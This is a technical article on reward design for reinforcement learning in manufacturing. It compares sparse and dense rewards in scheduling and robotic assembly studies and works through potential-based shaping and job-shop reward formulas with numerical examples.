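The first reward was a step function. With the waiting time $w$ scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an order earned 1 point for no wait, 0.5 for a wait of up to 0.3 and nothing for a longer one. The next three were a linear reward, $1-w$, a squared one, $(1-w)^2$, and an exponential one. All four gave similar results, with the squared version slightly ahead. The best of all 117 functions tested was cubic.

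| Reward | Average wait (days) | On-time deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Steps (starting point) | 16.3 | 42.7% |
| Squared | about 16 | about 48% |
| Cubic | 12.8 | 49.5% |
| Worst published results | 42.3 | 13.5% |

Next, the researchers mixed the squared reward with a sparse one, given at the end of the episode and based on the average wait. Mixtures with 25%, 50% and 75% of the weight on the sparse reward all did worse than the dense reward alone, and purely sparse rewards did worse still. Strong penalties for forbidden choices also made performance much worse, as did widening the reward's range from 0–1 to 0–16.

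The poor result for purely sparse rewards makes sense because each order's waiting time is available as soon as the agent places the order, and the 30 waiting times add up to the total. A reward of $1-w$ per order therefore gives detailed feedback without changing the goal (ignoring discounting), so a sparse reward is less detailed and no more accurate.

The results for the mixtures are harder to explain. In the 50% version, the dense part can earn up to 15 points over 30 orders and the sparse part only 0.5. Even in the 75% version, the sparse part accounts for at most 9% of the possible total. These mixtures are mostly scaled-down versions of the dense reward and should favour almost the same schedules. Their worse results may come from sensitivity to the size of the reward or from luck in training, and are weak evidence about mixed rewards in general.

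The penalties may have made the agents too cautious. An agent can avoid the penalty for choosing an occupied field by picking a late date, when the floor is empty, but this lengthens the wait. Since a forbidden choice has no effect on the schedule, action masking would have been a natural alternative.

The squared reward also changes the goal slightly. Two orders that each wait half the maximum time earn 0.25 points each, or 0.5 in total. If one order doesn't wait and the other waits the maximum, the total is 1 point. The linear reward gives a total of 1 point in both cases. An agent trained on the squared reward therefore has a reason to make one customer wait very long so that another can go first, and the average waiting time would not reveal this because it is the same in both cases.

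The paper also leaves unclear exactly what the cubic reward measures. The printed formula, $(1-\text{mean waiting time})^3$, uses the same quantity as the sparse term, and the paper does not specify whether the agent receives this reward after each order or only at the end.

Wegmann and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one use case, and that changing one factor at a time may miss the best combination. A penalty that worsens performance with one reward range might be harmless with another. The agent's inputs also changed with the performance measure, so some comparisons between measures reflect the change in inputs as well as the reward. The average wait more than tripled between the best and worst results, so the study is good evidence that the choice of reward matters, but it is weaker evidence for using a cubic reward in other applications.

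### Longer episodes and larger plants

An episode of thirty orders is short. Hoss, Link and Klarmann (2026), in *Scalable Production Scheduling*, trained agents on job-shop problems with a final reward that rises as the makespan approaches its theoretical minimum. They added a dense reward for keeping the jobs at a similar stage, so that no job falls far behind and delays the rest. They built it as potential-based shaping, which the next section explains.

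Without the dense part of the reward, the final reward was still enough to train the agent on small problems, but training no longer converged reliably once problems reached 20 jobs on 20 machines. A problem of that size requires 400 scheduling decisions, and the agent receives only one score for all of them, at the end.

Kuhnle, Kaiser and colleagues (2020), in *Designing an adaptive production control system using reinforcement learning*, found a more extreme failure. Their agent carries orders to and from eight machines in a simulated section of a semiconductor factory. It first has to learn which moves are possible. For example, it can't collect an order from an empty machine. Agents rewarded for each valid move ended up making at most 0.25 invalid choices per 100 valid ones. When the researchers instead gave a fixed reward after every 100th valid move, the agents chose only invalid moves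 for over a million steps. More frequent rewards helped, but the results remained worse than with the dense reward, and the researchers stopped testing sparse rewards.

This was a very hard test, however. The default discount factor was 0.9, so a reward 100 moves away was discounted to $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, of its value. The reward was also the same however well the agent had organised the moves. Kuhnle and colleagues defined sparse rewards based on machine utilisation and waiting time but did not test them. Their result therefore shows that a distant, heavily discounted, fixed reward doesn't work, but it is weaker evidence about a graded score at the end of a shift.

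Their dense rewards also had side effects. The researchers varied the rewards for taking orders to machines and for taking finished orders away. With slow transport, rewarding only deliveries to machines led to an average wait of 139 time units, compared with 73 when they rewarded only removals. Rewarding deliveries filled the work centre with stock, which kept the machines slightly busier (66.5% against 60.3%). The balance between the two rewards strongly affected waiting time and stock, although neither reward included them.

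In a full-sized factory, frequent rewards may provide no useful feedback. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training an agent to choose which batch of wafers a machine should process next. It uses a model factory with five machines, a public benchmark with over 1,000 machines, and a simulation of a real factory similar in size to the benchmark.

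One agent, trained with PPO, received an hourly reward based on output and lateness over the previous 24 hours. It clearly improved on the existing rules only in the five-machine factory. In the large benchmark, the agent made over 3,000 decisions in one or two simulated days, so about 60 or more decisions typically shared each hourly reward. Many effects of these decisions appeared only weeks later. The reward was dense in the sense of arriving often, but it carried little information about any single decision.

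The other agent received one score per episode, which lasted several weeks. The researchers trained it with an *evolution strategy*, which makes many slightly altered copies of a policy, runs each through a whole episode and moves the policy towards the copies that scored best. This doesn't require working out which decision caused the result. In the simulation of the real factory, the agent reduced lateness by up to 4% and raised output by up to 1%. The gains were larger in the two public models.

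The experiment shows that an agent can learn from a single score for a long episode, provided that the score is graded and the algorithm compares whole episodes. It doesn't show that the sparse reward was better, because the algorithm and the reward changed together. Stöckermann and colleagues suspect that PPO would also work in the large factories if it had far more computing power or a smoother dense reward. The evolution strategy also has drawbacks, including slower convergence and a need for small neural networks.

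### Assembly and the first success

In assembly, the final outcome is usually a yes or a no. An early and often-cited comparison comes from Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs*. They trained a real robot arm to insert a USB plug, starting five centimetres above the socket. The sparse reward was 1 when the plug made an electrical connection and 0 otherwise. The dense reward was

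$$r = -100\,\lVert x-x^*\rVert_1 \;-\; \frac{0.002}{\lVert x-x^*\rVert_2+\varepsilon} \;-\; 0.1\,f_z$$

Here $x$ is the position of the gripper, $x^*$ is the target, $\varepsilon$ is a small constant and $f_z$ is the vertical force. The two norms measure distance differently. After insertion, the force term changes sign, so pressing down earns a reward instead of a penalty.

The researchers also tried two ways of helping the agent. In one, it learned from demonstrations that a person had recorded with a joystick. In the other, called residual reinforcement learning, a simple hand-written controller moved the plug towards the socket and the agent learned corrections to the controller's movements. They tested each policy 25 times with the exact socket position and again with a 1 mm error in that position.

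| Method | Reward | Success, exact position | Success, 1 mm error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | Dense | 28% | 20% |
| Learning alone, SAC | Sparse | 16% | 8% |
| Learning alone, TD3 | Sparse | 44% | 28% |
| With demonstrations | Sparse | 100% | 32% |
| Residual | Dense | 100% | 84% |
| Residual, SAC | Sparse | 88% | 84% |
| Residual, TD3 | Sparse | 100% | 36% |
| Hand-written controller alone | None | 100% | 60% |

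Schoettler and colleagues concluded that the sparse reward gave substantially better final performance on this task, perhaps because the dense reward contained competing goals. The table supports this only for TD3 learning alone, which succeeded in 44% of trials with the sparse reward, against 28% for the dense reward. However, the dense results appear to come from SAC, which succeeded in only 16% of trials with the sparse reward. Each figure also comes from just 25 trials, so 44% against 28% is 11 successes against 7. Demonstrations or a hand-written controller made far more difference than the choice of reward.

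The idea of competing goals is still plausible, because the plug needs a firm push to go in and the dense reward penalises pushing until it is in. Also, with distances in metres and a negligible $\varepsilon$, the formula's two distance terms as printed give the highest reward about 4.5 mm from the target. The second minus sign may be a misprint, but if the robot trained on that formula, the reward discouraged it from covering the remaining distance.

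A third type of reward in the same study was based on how closely a camera image matched a picture of the finished insertion. It had a clearer flaw, which was that agents sometimes lowered the plug in front of or behind the socket, where the image looked similar. The hand-written controller prevented this by keeping the plug centred.

Recent work has made sparse rewards practical for much harder assembly tasks by increasing the chance of an early success. In *AlphaNIST*, Zhang, Akinola and colleagues (2026) trained one policy without demonstrations on 20 tasks from a standard test board, with parts including pegs, gears, connectors and nuts. The policy earned a reward only when a part came within 1 mm of its final position, with a small penalty for violent movement. It succeeded in 98.2% of simulated attempts.

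It did so by starting from many different states. Some episodes began with the part lying loose, others with it already in the gripper or partly assembled. The training program chose each starting state with a probability proportional to

$$\varepsilon_q+\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}$$

where $\hat p$ is the agent's recent success rate from that state and $\varepsilon_q$ is a small constant that keeps every state in use. The square root is 0.5 for a state the agent solves half the time and about 0.1 for one it solves 1% or 99% of the time. Practice is therefore concentrated on states where the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. As it learns to finish a nearly complete assembly, it begins to succeed from slightly earlier stages.

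Training on all 20 tasks together also helped the policy solve three precision tasks that single-task policies rarely managed. Agents with an added dense reward did not benefit from joint training in the same way. Zhang and colleagues point out that the balance between dense reward terms can shift with a part's size and shape, while "fully assembled" means the same for every part. The policy also learned to put a connector down and grip it again at a better angle, which a reward for closeness to the socket might have discouraged.

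Sparse and dense rewards may both fail when an agent is too unlikely to reach its first success. In *Play2Perfect*, Lum, Kedia and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated five-fingered robot hand on four assembly tasks. Agents trained from scratch had no successes after 24 hours, whether the reward was sparse or included rewards for grasping, lifting and following a path. Agents that had first practised moving simple objects into random positions learned all four tasks from sparse rewards in two to five hours. That practice used its own reward for lifting objects and reaching targets, so these agents still received dense guidance, but at an earlier stage of training.

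An agent can also learn from its failures. In *Autonomous robotic nanofabrication with reinforcement learning*, Leinen, Esders and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to lift single molecules out of a layer with the tip of a microscope. It earned +1 for success, −1 if the molecule came loose from the tip and 0.01 for every other step. Since each step raised the tip slightly, the agent effectively earned more for getting higher before failing. In simulation, a standard algorithm typically needed more than 150 attempts, too many for a real tip that changes over time. The researchers kept the same reward but changed the algorithm so that it learned more from each failure, which made the task feasible on the real microscope.

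If the agent can reach the goal early in training, the choice between sparse and dense rewards may affect only training time. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two for turning a crystal to a target orientation. With a sparse reward of a constant −1 per step and +100 at the target, the agent learned more slowly than with a dense reward but reached the same final performance.

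### How closely a dense reward tracks the goal

A dense reward can track one part of a task and miss another. In the connector-assembly experiments of *SHaRe-RL* (2025), a dense reward guided the agent along the direction of insertion but hardly changed when the connector rotated. The agent stayed above the opening and rarely lined the connector up well enough to enter. An agent with a sparse reward spent its time in the right area, but it also had demonstrations and a structured task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. When the researchers replaced this second agent's learning algorithm with PPO, its success rate was only 5%, so success with the sparse reward also depended on an algorithm that could learn from few successes.

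Dense rewards can also differ greatly in how well they train an agent. *Event2Reward* (2026) reports tests on real robots in which the dense reward came from separate models that estimated progress from experience. Replacing the strongest earlier model with a new one, under the same learning settings, raised average success on three precise insertion tasks from 37.8% to 60.0%.

An agent can succeed with a dense reward and still learn a fragile method. Lum and colleagues made one of their tasks easier by propping up the peg at the start. After more than 100 hours of training, an agent with the dense reward inserted the peg almost every time, but it balanced the peg on its thumb instead of gripping it. A sideways push of 10 newtons cut its success rate to about 20%, and stronger pushes cut it to zero. The agent that had practised with other objects stayed above 75% under the strongest push.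 The reward did not require a firm grip, and training without disturbances gave the agent little reason to learn one.

Arithmetic can reveal some conflicts before training. Lian, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Hierarchical Policy Learning for High-Precision Cylindrical Assembly under Tight Tolerances*, pay 50 points for joining two large cylinders and deduct 50 for failure. They also pay up to 0.3 points per step for being close to the right position and up to 0.3 for the right angle. An agent that hovers just short of the goal could therefore collect up to 0.6 points per step. Without discounting, it would earn more than the 50-point prize after 84 steps. But with their discount factor of 0.98, even endless hovering is worth at most

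$$\frac{0.6}{1-0.98}=30 \text{ points,}$$

so finishing is still better. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit would be 60 and hovering could win, unless the penalty for running out of time came soon enough to outweigh it.

*DenseReward* (2026) describes a safeguard in which designers keep the final success reward and scale the dense reward so that its total over an episode stays comparable to the success reward. In simulated manipulation tasks, this combination matched or beat the success reward alone. The agent had already learned from demonstrations, so it didn't depend on the dense reward to find its first success.

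### A procedure for choosing

These results suggest the following order of work. No study has tested the procedure as a whole.

1. *Write the sparse reward first.* It should state the final outcome as directly as the plant can measure it. Even if the agent never trains on it, engineers can use it to judge the results.

2. *Check whether the objective is a sum.* If waiting time, energy or lateness builds up during the episode, pay for each part as soon as it is known. This suits tasks like the Munich one. If a decision's effects appear only much later, as in the large semiconductor factories, frequent payments may not help.

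3. *For a yes-or-no outcome, measure the chance of an early success.* Run the untrained agent and count. If it never succeeds in $n$ independent episodes, its true success rate is probably below $3/n$ (with 95% confidence), so 300 failures in a row suggest a rate below 1%. Multiply the estimated rate by the number of training episodes the team can afford. If the answer is only a handful of successes, the sparse reward is unlikely to work as things stand.

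4. *Make success easier before adding rewards.* Start some episodes close to the goal, provide demonstrations, build on an existing controller or let the agent practise simpler tasks. Then count again. These changes leave the final reward intact, and in the USB experiments they mattered more than the choice between sparse and dense.

5. *If the final score is graded but covers hundreds of decisions, check the discount factor.* It should leave the score enough weight at the start of the episode. If training still fails, add a dense signal designed to preserve the goal, or try an algorithm that compares whole episodes.

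6. *Test any dense reward on known behaviour.* Score a good run, a clumsy success, a near miss and an agent that hovers beside the goal. If the near miss or the hovering agent scores higher than the good run, change the formula before training. Also check that the reward responds to everything that matters, including rotation and force.

7. *Train a few agents with each remaining option.* Use several random starting points, and compare the agents on the plant's own measures, since totals from different reward formulas are not comparable. A later section covers how to avoid tuning the reward too closely to the test.

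On the panel line, an end-of-shift reward for orders completed on time in the right colour would match the goal well. But at $\gamma=0.99$, discounting would make that reward almost negligible early in the shift, so the engineers can reward each order when it is finished instead. The agent may still rarely try switching to blue, because it loses twenty minutes of output before any blue order earns a reward. Starting some training shifts with the booth already set to blue would let it learn the value of blue orders without a bonus for switching colours.

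## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the goal

A bonus for switching colours would encourage the panel-line agent to try blue, but the agent could also keep collecting the bonus by switching back and forth. *Reward shaping*, which adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning, carries this risk whenever the agent can earn the same reward repeatedly. One form, *potential-based shaping*, removes the risk by deducting the reward for progress when the agent loses that progress.

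### A bonus that pays for rework

On an example production line, a part moves from a waiting area to welding and then to inspection. At inspection, the agent can release the part as finished, which earns 10 points and ends the episode, or send it back to welding for rework. Each move takes one step. To help the agent learn, the engineers also give it 1 point whenever a part enters welding.

Suppose the first weld is good. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that welds the part once and releases it two steps later earns

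$$1 + 0.99^2 \times 10 \approx 10.8.$$

An agent that keeps sending the same part back earns

$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99^2} \approx 50.3.$$

The best policy under this reward never finishes a part. Endless rework earns a higher return than finishing the part whenever the bonus is above $10\,(1-0.99^2)$, or about 0.2 points, so lowering the bonus helps only if it drops to that level or below. The engineers could give the bonus only for a part's first weld, but they would then have to find every other loop in the plant and block it the same way.

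In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles near its starting point, because it was rewarded for the part of each circle that took it closer to the goal and was not penalised for the rest.

### Paying for changes in a score

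Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out the general remedy in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*. The engineers give every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*. Whenever the plant moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent receives its normal reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

On the welding line, the engineers might choose a potential of 0 for waiting, 1 for welding, 2 for inspection and 0 for a finished part. These shaping rewards replace the welding bonus:

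| Move | Shaping reward | Normal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to welding | 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99 | 0 |
| Welding to inspection | 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98 | 0 |
| Inspection back to welding | 0.99 × 1 − 2 = −1.01 | 0 |
| Inspection to finished | 0.99 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 10 |

To see the effect on the return, add up the discounted shaping rewards over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \big[\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big] = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

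Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum *telescopes* to its two end terms. If the episode ends in a state with zero potential, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ is zero. If the episode never ends, that term shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, provided that $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In both cases the shaping rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state.

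The waiting area has a potential of zero, so endless rework now earns exactly zero in total. The agent gains 0.99 when the part first enters welding, then loses about 0.02 on each later round trip, and over an endless run these losses cancel the initial gain. Finishing the part also earns nothing from shaping in total, but it brings the normal reward of 10 points two steps later, which is worth 9.8 after discounting.

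The same reasoning applies from any state. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the highest expected return available after taking action $a$ in state $s$. With shaping it becomes

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

Shaping lowers the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. The potentials cancel along every path, so this also holds when machines break down at random.

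Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any shaping reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one task. Such a reward may still be safe in a particular plant, but the engineers then have to check for possible loops and shortcuts themselves.

The potential can also use information that the finished controller won't have, such as a part's exact temperature in the simulator, because the agent needs shaping rewards only during training.

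### Where the guarantee breaks down

The guarantee depends on the potential at the end of an episode. Suppose the engineers use potentials ten times larger, 10 for welding and 20 for inspection, and the agent can also scrap a part at inspection. Scrapping earns nothing and ends the episode. If a finished part has a potential of 0 but the engineers leave a scrapped part at 20, the last step earns

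- 10 + 0.99 × 0 − 20 = −10 for finishing the part, and
- 0 + 0.99 × 20 − 20 = −0.2 for scrapping it.

The agent therefore learns to scrap every part. Once scrapped parts also have a potential of 0, scrapping earns −20 and finishing a part is again the better choice.

The final potential at a time limit should depend on why the episode stops. If the shift ends after 480 steps, the final potential should be zero, and the agent loses its credit for unfinished parts. If the training program stops at 480 steps only for convenience and the plant would have kept running, the last state should keep its usual potential, and the learning algorithm should add an estimate of the rewards that would have followed.

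Another mistake is to use different discount factors for shaping and learning. *Scalability and Performance Trade-offs Between Q-Learning and Parallel Intensified Simulated Annealing* (Burdett and Corry, 2026) prints the shaping term as $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, without $\gamma$, and explores discount factors from 0.1 to 1. The formula is correct when $\gamma$ is 1. At any lower value, the potentials no longer cancel, and the leftover terms add a small reward for each step in a state with a high potential.

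On the welding line at $\gamma = 0.99$, this error is harmless with potentials of 1 and 2, because endless rework earns about 1.5 points and finishing earns about 9.8. With potentials of 10 and 20, endless rework earns 15.0 points and finishing earns 10.1, so endless rework is again the better policy. Correct shaping preserves the best policy whatever the size of the potentials, but larger potentials magnify any mistake.

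Potentials can also change during training, for example when a neural network estimates them and keeps learning. Suppose welding has a potential of 1 when a part arrives and 3 by the time it leaves. The agent gains 1 point on arrival and loses 3 on departure, although its decisions did not cause the difference. The potentials cancel again if the program stores the value it used on arrival and subtracts that value on departure.

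Some algorithms, including SAC, learn from stored experience, and old records may contain rewards based on outdated potentials. The program can recalculate these rewards from the current potentials before each use. But every change in $\Phi$ shifts the values the agent is learning, so keeping the potentials fixed for long stretches of training is simpler.

Even with correct shaping, the agent may not find the best policy, just as Jueng's agents missed it on the grid. In Devidze's terms, potential-based shaping guarantees invariance but not informativeness. For example, if the engineers gave inspection a potential of −5, the agent would lose about 6 points by moving a part there from welding. It would get the points back by finishing the part, but it might start avoiding inspection before discovering this.

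The most informative potential is the best return still available from each state. On the welding line, this is 9.801 for waiting, 9.9 for welding and 10 for inspection. Every correct move then earns exactly zero in total, while sending a good part back earns

$$0.99\times 9.9-10\approx -0.2.$$

A state's value is the return that the best policy would earn from it. If the intermediate reward for each step is the discounted value of the new state minus the value of the old one, the agent can tell a good action from a bad one after a single step. Nobody knows these values for a real plant, but engineers can estimate them from the returns that an existing controller achieves from each state. A poor estimate may slow learning but doesn't change the best policy.

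### Job-shop rewards that match the makespan

For job-shop scheduling, researchers have devised many dense alternatives to a single final reward based on the makespan. Some add up exactly to the makespan, while others only tend to improve when it does.

For example, a workshop has one cutting machine and one paint booth. A long job needs two hours of cutting and then six hours of painting, and two short jobs need one hour of cutting each. If the long job goes first, it finishes at hour 8, and the short jobs finish at hours 3 and 4. If the short jobs go first, they finish at hours 1 and 2, but the long job finishes at hour 10.

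| Measure | Long job first | Short jobs first |
|---|---|---|
| Makespan (hours) | 8 | 10 |
| Total reward from changes in the lower bound | 0 | −2 |
| Total reward from the number of waiting jobs | −5 | −3 |

The second row follows a design described in *Solving the Job Shop Scheduling Problem with Graph Neural Networks*. At each state, the program calculates a lower bound $H(s)$, the earliest time at which all jobs could finish if operations not yet scheduled never had to queue for a machine. The agent's reward for each decision is the fall in this bound:

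$$r_k = H(s_k) - H(s_{k+1})$$

The bound never falls in the example, so the rewards are zero or negative. With $\gamma = 1$, their sum telescopes to $H(s_0) - C_{\max}$, where $C_{\max}$ is the makespan. The starting bound $H(s_0)$ is the same for every schedule, so maximising this sum also minimises the makespan. These rewards are equivalent to a final reward of $-C_{\max}$ plus potential-based shaping with $\Phi = -H$ and a final potential of zero.

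Intermediate rewards can add up to the exact total and still be badly timed. In the example, the bound starts at 8 hours. If the agent schedules the two short jobs first, the bound stays at 8, because the calculation leaves out the queue for the cutting machine. The bound rises to 10 only when the agent schedules the long job, which is by then the only one left. The penalty therefore follows a forced decision, and the agent still has to learn that its earlier decisions caused it.

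If the agent's penalty at each decision is the time since the previous one, the penalties also add up exactly to the makespan, as long as a last penalty covers the time until every job is finished.

The reward in the table's last row comes from Park, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Schedule Job-Shop Problems*. At every time step, the agent loses one point for each waiting job. The researchers describe a low total as "strongly associated" with a short makespan, but arithmetic shows that it measures something else. If all jobs are available at the start, each unfinished job is either on a machine or waiting. With $\gamma=1$, as in their experiments, the total penalty is therefore

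$$\sum_j (C_j - P_j),$$

where $C_j$ is the time at which job $j$ finishes and $P_j$ is its processing time. In a standard job shop the processing times are fixed, so this reward minimises the *average* finishing time instead of the last one. In the example it favours doing the short jobs first, which makes the whole schedule two hours longer.

Implementation details can also change the goal. Park and colleagues skip the time steps at which the agent has no real choice, but add up the penalties for those steps and include them in the next reward. If they had counted waiting jobs only at each decision, the reward would have penalized a long wait between decisions no more than a short one.

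*A Reinforcement Learning Environment For Job-Shop Scheduling* rewards the agent for the length of each operation it schedules, minus the idle time that this adds on the machines. Whether this matches the makespan depends on when the program stops counting. If every machine's idle time counts until the last job finishes, the total idle time is

$$\text{number of machines}\times C_{\max} - \text{total processing time},$$

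and the reward is exact. If a machine's idle time stops counting after its last operation, the reward penalises only the gaps before it. The designers describe their aim as having as few gaps as possible, which they call different from minimising the makespan but closely related. As evidence, they show that the makespan fell during training as the reward rose. Such a trend is reassuring, but it can't show that the best schedule under one measure is also the best under the other.

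A reward that is only correlated with the goal can still produce good schedules. On ten benchmark problems with 30 jobs and 20 machines, the agent trained on idle time found schedules about 10% shorter than those from the better of two simple dispatching rules. An engineer who uses such a reward should select the final policy by its makespan, because the policy with the highest reward may not produce the shortest schedule.

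Similar reward formulas can also set different goals. Burdett and Corry list two rewards for flexible job shops, in which an operation can run on any of several machines. The first is the change in the partial schedule's makespan after each decision, $C_{\max}(s)-C_{\max}(s')$. The second is $-C_{\max}(s')$, which penalises the whole partial makespan at every decision. They call both short-sighted, but with $\gamma=1$ the first reward adds up to the negative of the final makespan, so it is short-sighted only when the discount factor is low.

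Penalising the partial makespan after every decision changes which schedule is best, even without discounting. In the workshop example, doing the short jobs first gives partial makespans of 1, 2, 4 and 10 hours after the four decisions, a total of 17. Doing the long job first gives a total of at least 21, because the long painting operation is scheduled earlier and adds to more of the partial makespans. The agent would again do the short jobs first, although that schedule takes two hours longer.

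Burdett and Corry found that the choice of reward made little difference across 18 benchmark problems. Their program keeps the best schedule it finds during training, even if the final policy would not reproduce it. This probably makes the results less sensitive to the reward, because a policy trained toward a slightly wrong goal may still find a good schedule.

### Balancing warehouse robots

In *SOAR*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to robots that carry shelves to workstations, where people pick items for customers' orders. The goal is to minimise the makespan, which here is the working time of the robot that finishes last. The makespan is known only at the end, and it doesn't change when the other robots work more efficiently, so an agent gets no credit for improving their routes.

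The researchers therefore replace the maximum with a smoother measure, a scaled *p-norm* of the robots' working times so far:

$$\Phi(s) = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r} T_r^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

$N$ is the number of robots and $T_r$ is the accumulated working time of robot $r$. When $p$ is 1, this is the average working time. As $p$ grows, the busiest robot counts for more, and the measure approaches the maximum. Two robots are enough to show the effect:

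| Measure | Robots work 10 and 10 minutes | Robots work 1 and 11 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average ($p=1$) | 10 | 6 |
| $p=2$ | 10 | 7.8 |
| $p=8$ | 10 | 10.1 |
| Maximum | 10 | 11 |

A lower score is better, so at $p=2$ the agent would choose the uneven plan, even though its last robot finishes a minute later. At $p=8$ it would choose the even plan, which has the shorter makespan. But a high $p$ brings back the original problem, because extra work for the less busy robot hardly affects the score.

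The reward for each decision is $-(\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s))$, which penalises the agent as the measure grows. Tang and colleagues present it as following potential-based shaping, but they use it as the entire reward, without a separate reward for a short makespan. If they set the final potential to zero, as the standard guarantee requires, every policy would receive the same total reward and the agent would have nothing to learn. The reward works because the final potential keeps its value. With $\gamma = 1$, the rewards add up to minus the final p-norm, just as the lower-bound rewards add up to the makespan. The agent therefore minimises a substitute for the makespan, and $p$ determines how close the two are.

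The printed formulas also discount inconsistently. The reward uses $\gamma$ once per decision, while the learning algorithm uses $\gamma^{\Delta\tau}$, where $\Delta\tau$ is the time between decisions. If $\gamma$ were 0.99 per second and 20 seconds passed, the learning algorithm would discount the future by a factor of 0.82 and the reward formula by 0.99. The potentials therefore don't cancel exactly, which using $\gamma^{\Delta\tau}$ in both places would fix.

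In simulations on six data sets, the p-norm reward produced makespans 2% to 8% shorter than with the maximum as the potential, and 3% to 9% shorter than with the sum of working times. Tang and colleagues also tried values of $p$ from 2 to 32, and report that low values gave too little weight to the busiest robots, while 32 made training unstable.

The reward was not the main source of the system's advantage. The system normally makes a preliminary match of orders to shelves and delays the final assignment until a robot picks up a shelf. When the researchers replaced the preliminary matching with random allocation, makespans rose by 14% to 48%.

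The system then ran for seven days in a real warehouse with 198 robots. It processed 43.4 shelves per workstation per hour, compared with 42.0 for the warehouse's usual rules in a digital twin that received the same orders. This result supports the system as a whole, but the trial did not compare different rewards on the real robots.

### Learning a reward from stages

Writing a good potential takes knowledge of the task, and engineers may find it easier to say which stage a task has reached. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) learns a dense reward from such stage indicators. In one of its simulated tasks, a robot arm has to pick up an object and hold it still at a target position. Yes-or-no checks detect whether the gripper holds the object, whether the object is near the target, and whether everything has stopped moving.

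The simplest reward based on these checks is the stage number $k$, but it stays constant until the robot reaches the next stage. The researchers therefore train a classifier for each stage. The classifier for stage $k$ compares attempts that got beyond the stage with attempts that did not, and gives a higher score $D_k$ to states that resemble those in the more successful attempts. The full reward is

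$$R(s') = k + \tfrac{1}{3}\tanh\!\big(D_k(s')\big).$$

The tanh function keeps the classifier's contribution between −1/3 and +1/3, so the reward per step is always above 5/3 in stage 2 and below 4/3 in stage 1. However wrong a classifier is, it can't make the reward per step higher in an earlier stage than in a later one.

Comparing successful with failed attempts also makes the reward reusable. Some earlier methods train a classifier to distinguish the agent's behaviour from expert demonstrations. As the agent improves, its behaviour becomes nearly identical to the demonstrations and the classifier can no longer tell them apart, but successful attempts still differ from failed ones.

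Mu and colleagues learned a reward from 74 objects and used it to train a new agent on 1,600 others. They did the same with taps (10 for learning, 50 for testing) and cabinet doors (4 and 6). In all three tasks, the learned reward trained agents better than stage numbers alone. It performed about as well as hand-written rewards for picking up objects and turning taps, but not for opening doors. The hand-written door reward took over 100 lines of code, compared with two yes-or-no checks for the learned one.

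The number of stages mattered more than their exact definitions. In the picking task, a reward learned with two stages instead of three still worked but trained the agent more slowly, and a reward with only one stage failed. Changing the distance that counts as "near the target" from 2.5 cm to 5 or 10 cm had little effect on training.

This reward does not have the potential-based form, because it rewards the agent at every step for the stage it is in. Mu and colleagues argue that it encourages success because the success state gives the highest reward. That holds if the robot can stay in the success state and keep collecting its reward, as when it holds an object still. The argument can fail when success ends the episode, as on the welding line. If welding earns 1 point, inspection 2 and finishing 3, alternating endlessly between welding and inspection earns a discounted total of about 150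 points at $\gamma = 0.99$, while going straight through to finishing earns about 5.9.

An engineer could avoid this by freezing the learned reward and using it as a potential, set to zero in every state that ends the episode. The agent would then earn points for moving to a later stage and lose them for going back, and only the original reward would determine whether finishing the part is worthwhile.

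## Learning when the reward arrives long after the action

A shaped reward requires some sign of progress during the task. If a laboratory measures the yield of a chemical batch only after the batch is finished, engineers may have nothing reliable to score while it is running. The agent then has to learn from a reward that arrives long after most of its actions.

### Three kinds of delay

*Process lag* comes from the physics of the plant, as with the late operating costs in the benchmark of Hein and colleagues. If every part of the reward lags by the same $k$ steps and the process never stops, the best policy stays the same, because discounting shrinks all the affected rewards by the same factor, $\gamma^k$. If the episode ends, the last $k$ rewards would be lost. The formal definition of reward delay in *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) avoids this by adding the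 outstanding rewards to the final step.

An *end-of-batch result* is not available until the batch ends, though the plant may produce many other readings before then. Chip factories, for example, usually judge a schedule by lateness and the time each order spends in the factory. Tassel, Kovács and colleagues (2023) point out in *Semiconductor Fab Scheduling with Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning* that these measures can mislead until the schedule is complete, and some products take up to three months to make.

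An agent may also have to wait a long time before the decisive action, even if the reward follows that action immediately. Suppose an oven cures a part in 300 minutes. Opening the door at the right time earns 1 point, opening it early earns 0.1, and either ends the episode. An untrained agent that opens the door with a probability of 1% each minute keeps it closed for the full 300 minutes in about 5% of episodes. If the agent is equally likely to open the door or wait, it almost never gets that far. Starting some episodes at minute 290, a simple form of curriculum training, would let it discover the larger reward.

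### How discounting changes the goal

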